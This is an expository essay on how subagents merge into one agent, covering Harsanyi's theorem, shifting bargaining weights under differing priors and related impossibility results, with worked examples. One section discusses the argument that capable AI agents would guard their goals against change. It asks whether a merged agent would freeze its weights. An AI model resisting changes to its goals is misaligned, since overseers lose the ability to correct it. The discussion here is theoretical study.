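# Harsanyi's theorem and shifting bargaining weights when subagents merge

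## Subagents, mergers and the question of whether a bargain lasts

A subagent is a part of an agent that a theorist treats as an agent in its own right, with its own wants and beliefs. The whole agent might be a person whose subagents are drives, a company made up of departments, or a machine that two owners bought together. Subagents that want different things can fight over each decision, or they can merge by agreeing on one rule for all decisions and leaving a single decision-maker to carry it out. Such a merger is a bargain, and a bargain that looks fair when it is made may no longer look fair after the decision-maker has spent some years learning about the world.

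### A drive to work and a drive to rest

For example, Mara has a report to write and a free Saturday. One drive pushes her to get the report written, and another pushes her to spend the day on the sofa. To model the two drives as subagents, a theorist writes down two things for each.

A subagent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the subagent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. In this example, the work drive's utility is 10 for a Saturday of work and 0 for a Saturday of rest, and the rest drive's utilities are the reverse.

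The other is a prior, the probabilities the subagent assigns before the merged agent has observed anything. Mara will wake up either fresh or tired. The work drive assigns an 80% probability to fresh, and the rest drive assigns only 30%. Two parts of one person can disagree about a matter of fact in this way, much as someone might set a 5 a.m. alarm in the evening and silence it in the morning.

### Why theorists split one agent into several

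The standard theory of choice gives an agent one utility function and defends this with coherence theorems, by which, roughly, a system whose choices fit no utility function must be wasting resources or open to exploitation. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that some systems have no utility function yet avoid both problems. For example, a diner might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for pepperoni, but trade either for a pizza with both. Nobody can charge this diner for a series of trades that ends with the original pizza. The diner's preferences are stable but incomplete, because the diner ranks neither topping above the other and, when offered one for the other, keeps the current pizza.

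A committee of two behaves exactly this way if one member cares about pepperoni, the other cares about mushrooms, and both must agree before the committee acts. Wentworth showed that for any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, there is a committee of utility maximisers with veto powers that would make the same choices. The real-world example was financial markets, which are very hard to exploit but generally have no utility function of their own, because what a market will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Human choices also depend a good deal on the path that led up to them, and Wentworth guessed that a committee of negotiating subagents describes people better than a single maximiser does.

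The argument concerns behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that examining the system's internals would reveal the members. It also left out uncertainty, which Wentworth called a wide-open problem. Later formal work centres on probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and uses the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the subagent's utility, so the same distribution represents both beliefs and desires. The theorems on merging have to keep beliefs and desires separate because they depend on what happens when a subagent is right about the facts and wants something the others don't.

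### Why the parts would merge

Without a merger, Mara might well spend Saturday at the desk with the report open and a phone in one hand, and get neither a report nor a rest. Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk*, a short lecture on how self-improving AI systems would behave, that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. This reason for merging grows stronger as the stakes rise. *Values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the writer Scott Alexander on two superintelligent AIs in conflict. The loser of a war between them might do terrible damage before it was defeated, and if both could foresee who would win, fighting would be pointless. They could instead become one system that holds both sets of values, weighted by each side's strength or chance of winning.

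A subtler kind of waste led Wentworth to take back part of the 2019 argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) describe two people, John and David, who share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. Either can veto a swap. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair never moves from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

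A contract fixes this. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If one swap comes up more often than the other, the contract could leave someone worse off, so Wentworth and Lorell have the pair draw lots at the signing to decide which vetoes actually lapse. The pair chooses odds that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. The net effect is that some mushroom turns into pepperoni, and both gain. If both vetoes lapse, the pair has a single ranking of pizzas and acts like one utility maximiser. Vetoing subagents therefore have an ongoing reason to contract, or to rewrite the system they belong to, until they are one agent.

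This is a reason to merge, but merging isn't necessary. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, without filling in the missing preferences, provided it looks ahead and chooses among whole plans. If John and David could foresee the pepperoni offer, they would accept the anchovy to get it, even without a contract. The case for merging is stronger when the subagents can't plan jointly from one decision to the next, which is perhaps usual for drives.

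Wentworth and Lorell also assumed that John and David expect the same offers. If John and David expect different offers, they may find no odds that both like, though people who disagree about the future can bet on it.

### What the parts agree on

The subagents agree on a policy, which is a complete rule for what the merged agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. Mara's Saturday has one observation (fresh or tired) and two options (work or rest), so there are four policies, plus any lottery among them. The table gives each drive's expected utility, calculated using that drive's own probabilities.

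| Policy | Work drive expects | Rest drive expects |
|---|---|---|
| Work whatever happens | 10 | 0 |
| Rest whatever happens | 0 | 10 |
| Work if fresh, rest if tired | 8 | 7 |
| Rest if fresh, work if tired | 2 | 3 |
| Toss a coin on Friday night | 5 | 5 |

A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for every subagent, each judging by its own beliefs at the time of the merger. The coin toss is not Pareto optimal, because both drives would rather work if fresh and rest if tired. That alternative is Pareto optimal. The criterion doesn't measure fairness, so working whatever happens is also Pareto optimal, even though it gives the rest drive nothing. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) makes the same observation about a machine that serves one of its two owners and ignores the other.

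The choice among the efficient policies depends on the subagents' weights. A subagent's initial weight is the multiplier on its expected utility that the parties fix when they agree to merge. With a weight of 0.5 for each drive, the policy of working if fresh and resting if tired scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5, against 5 for the coin toss and for either unconditional policy. It has the highest score as long as the work drive's initial weight is between about 0.27 and 0.78. Above that range, Mara works whether she is fresh or tired.

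A subagent's effective weight is its initial weight times the probability it assigned to the observations so far, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. Suppose Mara wakes up fresh, which the work drive gave a probability of 0.8 and the rest drive 0.3. Multiplying by their initial weights of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the effective weights are 0.73 for work and 0.27 for rest. If Mara had woken up tired, they would have been 0.22 and 0.78. Because the utilities are symmetrical, the drive with the larger weight in the morning decides how Mara spends the day, which reproduces the agreed policy exactly.

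Harsanyi's theorem says that when everyone shares a prior, an efficient merged agent maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that when priors differ, the weights must shift towards the parties whose priors better predicted the merged agent's observations. Their parties are people, companies or states that share a machine, but the mathematics applies to anything with a utility function and a prior. The result assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs when they make the agreement and still disagree, having already learned what they wanted to from the disagreement.

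### Which goal a merged agent would protect

Many writers on AI expect a capable agent to guard its goals against change. Omohundro argued that an agent that wants something now will get less of it if its future self wants something else. He allowed a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that visibly adopts a taste for revenge to deter others. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the modification and judges the future by its current utility function. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the argument also assumes the goal does not itself endorse the change.

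Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent which drops a goal on Monday is not irrational on Tuesday, when it fails to pursue a goal it no longer has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, needs two days to do it, and will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button. The critic said Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up the means to it. The dispute seems to depend on whether an agent judges a future without the goal by the goal it has today, which is the condition Everitt and colleagues had already identified.

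A merged agent's goal is a compromise, so before asking whether the agent will protect its goal, we have to define the compromise. Suppose Mara's drives sign an agreement that covers many Saturdays, with equal initial weights. The work drive always forecasts an 80% chance that she wakes up fresh, and the rest drive always forecasts 30%. On the first Saturday Mara wakes up fresh, so the effective weights become 0.73 for work and 0.27 for rest. On the second Saturday she wakes up tired. If the goal worth protecting is the pair of weights in force after the first Saturday, Mara works, since 0.73 is more than 0.27. If it is the whole agreed policy, the tired morning shifts the weights to 0.43 for work and 0.57 for rest, and Mara rests.

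Should a merged agent that protects its goal protect the present weights or the policy that changes them? If it should protect the weights, drift (any movement of the effective weights over time) erodes the compromise, and a prudent agent would stop it. If it should protect the policy, drift carries out the compromise, and freezing the weights would break the agreement with one of the parties. The assumption in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* doesn't fit well here, because the policy the drives agreed to does endorse the change.

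How much the answer matters depends on how the weights change. If the two drives share a prior, the weights never change, because both drives give every observation the same probability and the common factor cancels in the rescaling. Protecting the weights is then the same as protecting the policy.

The weights may also shift for a while and then settle. Suppose each drive starts with its own guess about how often Mara wakes up fresh and revises it each morning. As their forecasts converge, new mornings barely favor one forecast over the other, and the weights settle at a split that neither drive could have predicted. Both drives keep some influence, though perhaps in very unequal amounts.

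The weights may also move until one subagent has all of the weight. If the drives never revise their estimates of 80% and 30%, and Mara wakes up fresh on eight of the first ten Saturdays, the rest drive's effective weight falls below half a percent. A run of tired mornings could still raise it again. But if Mara wakes up fresh about four times in five, the rest drive will soon be part of an agent that hardly ever acts for it, under terms it accepted because it expected to do well out of them.

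## Harsanyi's theorem: why an efficient merger maximises a weighted sum

People often confuse two results about merged agents. Harsanyi's theorem is about a merged agent's preferences over every possible gamble, while the other, a geometric result, is only about the policy the agent carries out. Both give a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, but from different assumptions.

Mara could also spend her Saturday working in the morning and resting in the afternoon, which suits both drives fairly well, or dawdling at her desk, which suits neither. We now assume the drives agree about all the probabilities.

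| Saturday | Work drive's utility | Rest drive's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 10 | 0 |
| Work, then rest | 7 | 7 |
| Rest all day | 0 | 10 |
| Dawdle | 3 | 3 |

### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, stated the theorem for a society and its members. He assumed every member obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An agent obeys these if it can rank any two gambles, has no cycles in its ranking, keeps the same preference between two gambles when someone mixes the same chance of a third gamble into both, and treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Such an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility.

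Harsanyi assumed that society obeys the axioms too. The only link he needed between society and its members was Pareto indifference, the condition that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. It follows that society's utility function U is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

In a merger, the subagents are the members and the merged agent is the society. Everyone accepts the same probabilities for each gamble, an assumption that is easy to overlook.

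### A proof with four Saturdays

Peitler and Schlag (2024) say in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, and they sketch a replacement that uses only linear algebra. They write the members' utilities as a matrix with a row for each member and a column for each outcome, and add a row of ones to allow for the constant b. They then have to show that society's utilities are a linear combination of these rows.

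Start with the first three Saturdays, and suppose the merged agent gives them utilities of 6, 7 and 4. The weights and the constant must then satisfy three equations:

- 10a₁ + b = 6
- 7a₁ + 7a₂ + b = 7
- 10a₂ + b = 4

The solution is a₁ = 0.6, a₂ = 0.4 and b = 0. Any other three utilities would also have had a solution, because none of the three columns is a combination of the other two. So far the argument hasn't used Pareto indifference.

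The value of the fourth Saturday, dawdling, follows from comparing two coin tosses. Mara could toss a coin between working all day and resting all day, or between the half-and-half day and dawdling. Each drive expects 5 from either toss, so both are indifferent, and the merged agent must be too. Its utilities for the two full days therefore have the same total as its utilities for the other two days. That makes dawdling worth 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 to the merged agent, which is what the weights 0.6 and 0.4 give. When there are more outcomes, Peitler and Schlag set aside the dependent columns one at a time and use pairs of gambles like these to work out their values.

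The two coin tosses also show why the merged agent adds the drives' utilities. In one toss, a drive wins only when the other loses, while in the second they do well or badly together. Each drive is indifferent between the two tosses, so the merged agent must be too. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive the whole theorem from a similar comparison, in which Ann and Bob each get a fruit they like, either on the same result of a coin toss or on opposite results. They trace the problem in Harsanyi's proof to an assumption he didn't state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. Later proofs by linear algebra don't need this assumption.

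### Which conditions keep the weights positive

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. A merged agent with weights of −1 and −1 is indifferent whenever both drives are, but it most prefers to spend Saturday dawdling. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that the condition allows society to prefer the opposite of what every member prefers.

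Stronger conditions rule this out, and Pivato lists them in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Under semistrong Pareto, the merged agent finds one gamble at least as good as another whenever every subagent does, which ensures that no weight is negative. Under strong Pareto, the merged agent also strictly prefers one gamble to another whenever every subagent finds it at least as good and at least one strictly prefers it, which ensures that all the weights are positive.

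Even positive weights may not be unique. If Mara could only work all day or rest all day, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would rank every gamble in the same order as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are unique (apart from a common factor) only if each subagent has a preference between some pair of gambles that leaves the others indifferent. The half-and-half day provides such a pair for the rest drive. The work drive is indifferent between that day and a lottery with a 70% chance of all work and a 30% chance of all rest, since it expects 7 from both. The rest drive expects 7 from the half-and-half day and only 3 from the lottery. So the merged agent's preference between the two depends only on the rest drive's weight.

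### Why an efficient policy has weights

Subagents that are about to merge are choosing a policy and want it to be Pareto optimal. They may not care about axioms for the merged agent, but the geometric result shows that Pareto optimality is enough for the policy to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

We can plot each Saturday as a point, with the work drive's utility on the horizontal axis and the rest drive's utility on the vertical axis. If Mara can also choose by lottery, she can reach every point on the straight line between any two Saturdays. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, a shape with no dents. Here it is a four-sided figure with the Saturdays at its corners.

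The points that both drives prefer to any given Pareto-optimal point lie above it and to its right, and Mara can't attain any of them. They form a convex region, as the attainable points do. When two convex regions don't overlap, a straight line separates them, and here the line passes through the Pareto-optimal point. Every point on the line has the same weighted sum of utilities, with weights that depend on the slope. No attainable point has a higher sum, because they all lie on or below the line. Neither weight can be negative, because part of the preferred region would then fall on the same side of the line as the attainable points.

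If the work drive has weight w, working all day scores 10w, working and then resting scores 7, resting all day scores 10(1 − w), and dawdling scores 3. Mara therefore works all day if w is above 0.7, rests all day if w is below 0.3, and works and then rests if w is in between. She never dawdles, because working and then resting scores higher at every weight.

The lotteries are necessary. Suppose the half-and-half day had been worth only 4 to each drive. If Mara couldn't randomise, that day would still be Pareto optimal, because every alternative is worse for one of the drives. But it wouldn't maximise the weighted sum under any weights, because it always scores 4 and one of the two full days always scores at least 5. If she can toss a coin between the full days, both drives expect 5 from the toss, so the half-and-half day is no longer Pareto optimal.

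The same geometry applies to an agent that acts many times. A standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, in which each action earns rewards and may change the state of the world. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the long-run returns of all the policies in this model form a convex shape with flat sides, and that non-random policies reach every corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that if the agent's overall score improves whenever one objective improves and no other gets worse, the agent needs to mix at most as many non-random policies as it has objectives, so at most two for two subagents.

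The geometric result doesn't imply that the merged agent ranks policies by a weighted sum. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, an online essay that makes a similar argument with tangent lines, stresses this. Suppose a merged agent ranks policies by multiplying the two drives' expected utilities. It picks the half-and-half day, which scores 49. An agent that added the utilities with equal weights would pick the same day. But if only the two full days are available, the multiplying agent strictly prefers a coin toss between them, which scores 25, to either day, which scores 0. An agent that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms never prefers a toss to both of its outcomes.

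For a merger, the geometric result is generally more useful than Harsanyi's theorem, because the subagents are agreeing on a policy and only need to check that it is efficient. Harsanyi's theorem implies more about the merged agent, but only if we first accept that the merged agent should obey the axioms.

### What the weights leave open

Neither result determines how large the weights should be, and "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes each drive's utility scale. The rest drive could multiply all its utilities by 10 without changing its preference between any two gambles. With weights of 0.5 each, resting all day would then score 50, against 38.5 for the half-and-half day and 5 for working all day. To restore the original choice, the drives would have to divide the rest drive's weight by 10, which gives weights of about 0.91 for work and 0.09 for rest after rescaling them to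 sum to 1.

Zero weights cause a different problem. If the rest drive has no weight, the merged agent doesn't care whether Mara spends a working day in a comfortable chair or on a hard stool, so it might choose the stool even though the chair is better for the rest drive and no worse for the work drive. Yet some efficient policies need a zero weight. Suppose Mara can divide the day as finely as she likes, and even a minute's rest makes the work drive slightly worse off. Working all day may then be Pareto optimal. But if the work drive's loss shrinks fast enough compared with the rest drive's gain as the rest gets shorter, any positive weight on the rest drive, however small, will lead the merged agent to choose a little rest.

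At a weight of exactly 0.7 on the work drive, working all day ties with the half-and-half day. Both score 7, and so does every lottery between them. These lotteries make up a flat stretch of the frontier, the edge of the attainable set where the Pareto-optimal points lie. The weights don't determine which option to choose, so the subagents must also agree on a tie-break.

### How a bargain might set the weights

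One natural source of weights is what each subagent gets if they fail to agree. Suppose Mara dawdles whenever her drives can't agree, so each has a fallback worth 3. John Nash proposed choosing the point that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Here that is the half-and-half day, where each drive gains 4. Any weight on work between 0.3 and 0.7 would produce the same choice.

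Now suppose the work drive usually wins an open conflict, so that its fallback is worth 8 and the rest drive's is worth 1. Nash's solution becomes a lottery with roughly a 60% chance of working all day and a 40% chance of the half-and-half day, which gives expected utilities of about 8.8 for the work drive and 2.8 for the rest drive. This point lies on a flat stretch of the frontier, and the only weights that support it are 0.7 for work and 0.3 for rest. So the bargain determines both the weights and the choice among the points that tie under them. As Peitler and Schlag point out, no preference that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms generates Nash's solutions across different bargaining problems. But once the parties have chosen an efficient point, they can infer supporting weights from the frontier.

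Another approach is to standardise the scales. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms, including one that forbids the planner from favouring anyone by name. In one version of their rule, the planner rescales each individual's utilities so that their worst available option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. Mara's drives already have scales of equal length, so the planner gives them equal weight and picks the half-and-half day.

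Peitler and Schlag also apply the rule to one person's successive selves, who disagree about when to consume. If no self cares about past consumption, the rule recommends consuming more as life goes on, because earlier selves also enjoy the prospect of later consumption.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi offered his theorem in support of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities needn't measure well-being, and John Weymark later formalised the objection. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 if one has 10 units and the other has none. The weighted sum is therefore higher for the equal outcome, even though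 total well-being is the same in both.

*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) bases the objection on the difference between ordinal utility, which gives only a ranking, and cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps also matter. Sen and Weymark hold that utilitarianism needs cardinal utility, but that expected utility theory supplies only ordinal utility. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that words such as "well-being" didn't refer to any one precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one. If she is right, the dispute is mostly about what such words mean.

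None of this matters much for Mara's drives. Each drive decides whether to sign an agreement based on which gambles it prefers, and its utility function represents those preferences. The argument doesn't require the total to measure how good Mara's Saturday is.

The same goes for another of Sen's complaints, which d'Aspremont and Mongin take up in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi's theorem allows the weights to depend on the utility functions, whereas a utilitarian should fix the weights independently. In a bargain, we expect the weights to depend on what the parties want and on how well they would do without a deal. The objection matters again if someone defends the merger as good for Mara, or as fair to both drives, since these are claims about welfare.

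### Whether a weighted sum is too rigid

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued that a weighted sum is a poor way to merge agents. His example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. The merged agent gives all the cakes to whichever of them has more weight. If their weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cakes, so if one of them is even slightly easier to supply, that agent can get them all. Alice and Bob might want their merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum can't include a value that neither of them already holds.

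Commenters replied that this is less bad than it sounds if Alice and Bob really value cakes this way. Suppose the merged agent has ten hours a day to bake. On half the days, a cake for Alice takes one hour and a cake for Bob takes two, and on the other days the times are reversed. If the agent always splits its hours evenly, each person gets an average of 3.75 cakes a day. If it always bakes for the person whose cakes take less time that day, each gets an average of 5. Alice gets nothing on half the days, but she is better off by her own utility function.

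If that seems wrong, it may be because most people value the tenth cake less than the first. *Total utilitarianism is fine* replies this way to the general form of the complaint. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, and there are ten cakes to share. With equal weights, Alice and Bob get five each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Alice gets about 6.9 and Bob about 3.1. The frontier is now curved, so a moderate change in the weights moves a moderate number of cakes.

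This also affects how much drift matters. If the frontier is straight, as in Ngo's example, a tiny movement of the weights across the point of equality transfers everything from one subagent to the other. On Mara's Saturdays, the weights could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and she would still work and then rest. So we can't tell how much either subagent gains or loses from the movement of the weights alone.

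Ngo also objected to settling the matter by a coin toss, because a merged agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. One commenter replied that Alice and Bob can toss the coin before they merge and use the result to set the merged agent's weights. They would still be choosing an efficient deal, and both could improve on an inefficient one by signing another.

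Ngo accepted these points for an idealised bargain but thought the approach fails under slightly more realistic conditions. Alice would gain by misreporting how much it takes to satisfy her, and whoever expected no more cake would be tempted to defect. He preferred procedures that reward honesty, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose, which doesn't require anyone to report their utilities. His criticism seems right about bargains between parties who can hide what they want, but it doesn't undermine either mathematical result. Such parties have a reason to accept some waste in return for a deal they can trust.

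### When the conditions hold only roughly

A real merged agent might sometimes choose slightly against the unanimous wishes of its subagents, perhaps because it settles for options that are good enough. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) bounds how far such an agent's utility can be from a weighted sum. Suppose that whenever every subagent finds gamble x at least as good as gamble y, the merged agent's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the merged agent's utility for every gamble, and the converse also holds.

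Mara's Saturdays illustrate the bound. Suppose the merged agent still assigns 6, 7 and 4 to the first three Saturdays but overrates dawdling at 3.4. It then values a coin toss between the half-and-half day and dawdling at 5.2, and a toss between the two full days at 5, although both drives are indifferent between the two tosses. This gap of 0.2 is its largest violation, so ε is 0.2. With weights of 0.55 on work and 0.35 on rest, plus a constant of 0.6, the weighted sum gives 6.1, 6.9, 4.1 and 3.3. Each value differs from the merged agent's utility by exactly 0.1, and no other weighted sum has a smaller maximum error.

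Nascimento relaxed only the Pareto condition. The subagents and the merged agent still have to obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms exactly, so the result doesn't cover a merged agent whose preferences violate them. The bound is also useless if ε is as large as the range of the merged agent's utilities.

Kurata and Nakamura relaxed a different assumption by allowing subagents who can't compare some gambles, like the diner who ranked neither pepperoni nor mushroom above the other. Each subagent then has a set of utility functions, and prefers a gamble only when it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Earlier work had shown that, under the usual Pareto condition, each of the merged agent's utility functions is a weighted sum of functions from the subagents' sets, one from each. But the merged agent could still leave many of the possible combinations unused. Kurata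 and Nakamura added the condition that if no subagent finds one gamble at least as good as another, the merged agent doesn't either. If there is a pair of outcomes that every utility function ranks the same way, the merged agent must then use every combination. A subagent's indecision therefore carries over to the merged agent, which may have no single set of weights to protect.

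## Why fixed weights fail when subagents hold different beliefs

The proof with four Saturdays relied on two coin tosses, and both of Mara's drives gave heads a 50% chance. Suppose instead that the work drive gives heads an 80% chance and the rest drive 30%. If Mara works all day on heads and rests all day on tails, the work drive expects 8 and the rest drive expects 7. If she has the half-and-half day on heads and dawdles on tails, they expect 6.2 and 4.2. The drives are no longer indifferent between the two tosses, so Pareto indifference doesn't apply, and we can't work out what dawdling is worth to the merged agent.

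This is why Harsanyi's theorem needs shared probabilities. In a 2020 interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch said that the theorem assumes everybody has access to the facts. Critch's 2017 paper has a small example of what goes wrong when beliefs differ.

### A bet about a cake

Alice and Bob share a robot that is about to find a cake and divide it. Each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint and a 10% chance that they will show it with a green tint, while Bob believes the reverse. The tint doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the cake, and each knows what the other thinks.

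If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The policy is in effect a bet on the color that each of them expects to win.

Critch showed that no robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's be 1 − r, and suppose the robot looks at the cake and then picks the division with the highest weighted sum of utilities. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting the cake scores 20 whatever r is. None of these scores depends on whether the cake is red or green.

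| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits the cake or gives Bob everything | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits the cake or gives Alice everything | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

Whatever the weight, at least one of them expects less than 27. This is true even if the robot uses the tint to break ties. With a weight of 1/3, for example, it could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29, so Alice would still prefer the bet. The robot could carry out the bet only at a weight where "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" tie for first place. They tie only at 1/2, where each scores 15 but splitting scores 20. If the robot couldn't split the cake,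 it could carry out the bet with a weight of 1/2 by using the tint to break the tie.

This doesn't contradict the geometric result, which concerns weights on what each party expects before the robot sees anything. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 at that stage and splitting scores 20. The bet has the highest score for any initial weight on Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82. Fixed weights fail when the robot uses them again after seeing the tint, because the two forecasts are no longer part of the calculation. To keep to the bet, the robot must scale each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the tint.

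Giving the robot its own forecast, such as an average of Alice's and Bob's, doesn't help. If it gives red a 50% chance and weights Alice and Bob equally, it values the bet at 15 and splits the cake. Other forecasts don't help either, because a robot with one forecast and fixed weights plans in advance to do whatever it would choose after looking, and the table already covers those choices.

### One group belief and one group utility

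Economists had found a more general version of this problem decades earlier. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that form a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs alone, form its values from its members' values alone, and then maximise expected utility. They proved that if such a procedure keeps any belief that all the members share and guarantees Pareto optimality, it must be dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the same member's beliefs.

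Hylland and Zeckhauser's result applies to procedures that must work for any group. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) showed that the difficulty arises even for a single group with given beliefs and tastes. Mongin assumed that the members and the group all obey the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which an agent's preferences reveal both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome.

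The result is simplest for two people. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives this case in a framework that also allows lotteries with known odds. Suppose Alice and Bob have different probabilities, and neither's utility function is a rescaled or inverted copy of the other's. If the group satisfies semistrong Pareto, one of them must be a dictator, meaning the group adopts that person's probabilities and utilities. If it must satisfy strong Pareto, even dictatorship fails and there is no solution. For larger groups, the theorems need more technical conditions on how varied the members are, and without them there can be exceptions.

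The cake shows why this happens. Suppose the robot can also throw the cake away, and Alice and Bob trust it to run a fair lottery. Consider two plans under which Bob never gets any cake:

- Alice gets the whole cake if the robot sees red, and otherwise the robot throws it away.
- Alice gets the whole cake with an 80% chance, whatever the robot sees.

Alice prefers the bet on red, which she values at 27, to the lottery, which she values at 24. Bob is indifferent. Under strong Pareto, the group must prefer the bet too, so it must think red is more than 80% likely. Suppose their roles are swapped, so that Bob gets the cake either if the robot sees green or with an 80% chance. By the same reasoning, the group must also think green is more than 80% likely, but red and green can't both be that likely.

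The group can avoid this problem only if it doesn't care whether one of them gets any cake. If it is indifferent between feeding Alice and throwing the cake away, it is also indifferent between Alice's two plans, so it can adopt Bob's forecast. This satisfies semistrong Pareto but makes Bob the dictator.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin traced the clash to cases where the parties all support a plan only because their beliefs are incompatible. We will call this spurious agreement. Alice and Bob each support the bet on the tint because they think the other is wrong. Mongin pointed out that the impossibility proof depends on applying the Pareto condition to at least one case like this. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler later showed that a narrower condition allows fixed weights again.

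### Giving up the group's forecast

The group can also respect every unanimous preference, including spurious ones, if it ranks plans by adding Alice's expected utility, calculated with her probabilities, to Bob's, calculated with his. If both prefer a plan, its total must be higher. Mongin showed that this solution always exists if the group's utility for an outcome may depend on the state of the world in which it occurs, and that only such weighted sums work.

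The drawback is that the group no longer has an identifiable forecast. In the equally weighted sum, giving Alice the cake contributes 27 if the tint is red and 3 if it is green, while giving Bob the cake contributes 3 if red and 27 if green. We could say that the group thinks red is 50% likely and values Alice's cake at 54 if the tint is red and 6 if it is green, with those values swapped for Bob's. We could also say that it thinks red is 90% likely and values Alice's cake at 30 in either case, but Bob's at about 3.3 if red and 270 if green. Both descriptions give the same ranking of plans.

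Mongin thought this gave up too much, because an agent without definite probabilities is hardly Bayesian. He also tried a stricter theory that lets utilities depend on the state but still determines the probabilities uniquely. Versions of the impossibility still held in that theory, although they needed stronger assumptions about how the members' tastes differ.

This drawback seems smaller for a merger, because Alice and Bob want the robot to carry out a policy and don't need it to have its own opinion about the tint. An economist advising a government may be in a different position, because citizens may reasonably ask what the government believes.

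### How much agreement is enough

Small disagreements can be harmless in a particular problem. If Alice and Bob each gave their favoured colour only a 60% chance, the bet would be worth 18 to each, so they would rather split the cake. They would both prefer the bet only if each were more than two-thirds confident.

But the impossibility theorems concern how the group ranks every possible plan, and even a tiny disagreement matters for that ranking. Suppose Alice thinks red is 51% likely and Bob thinks green is 51% likely. If we repeat the argument about thrown-away cakes with a 50% lottery instead of the 80% one, the group would have to think both colours more than 50% likely.

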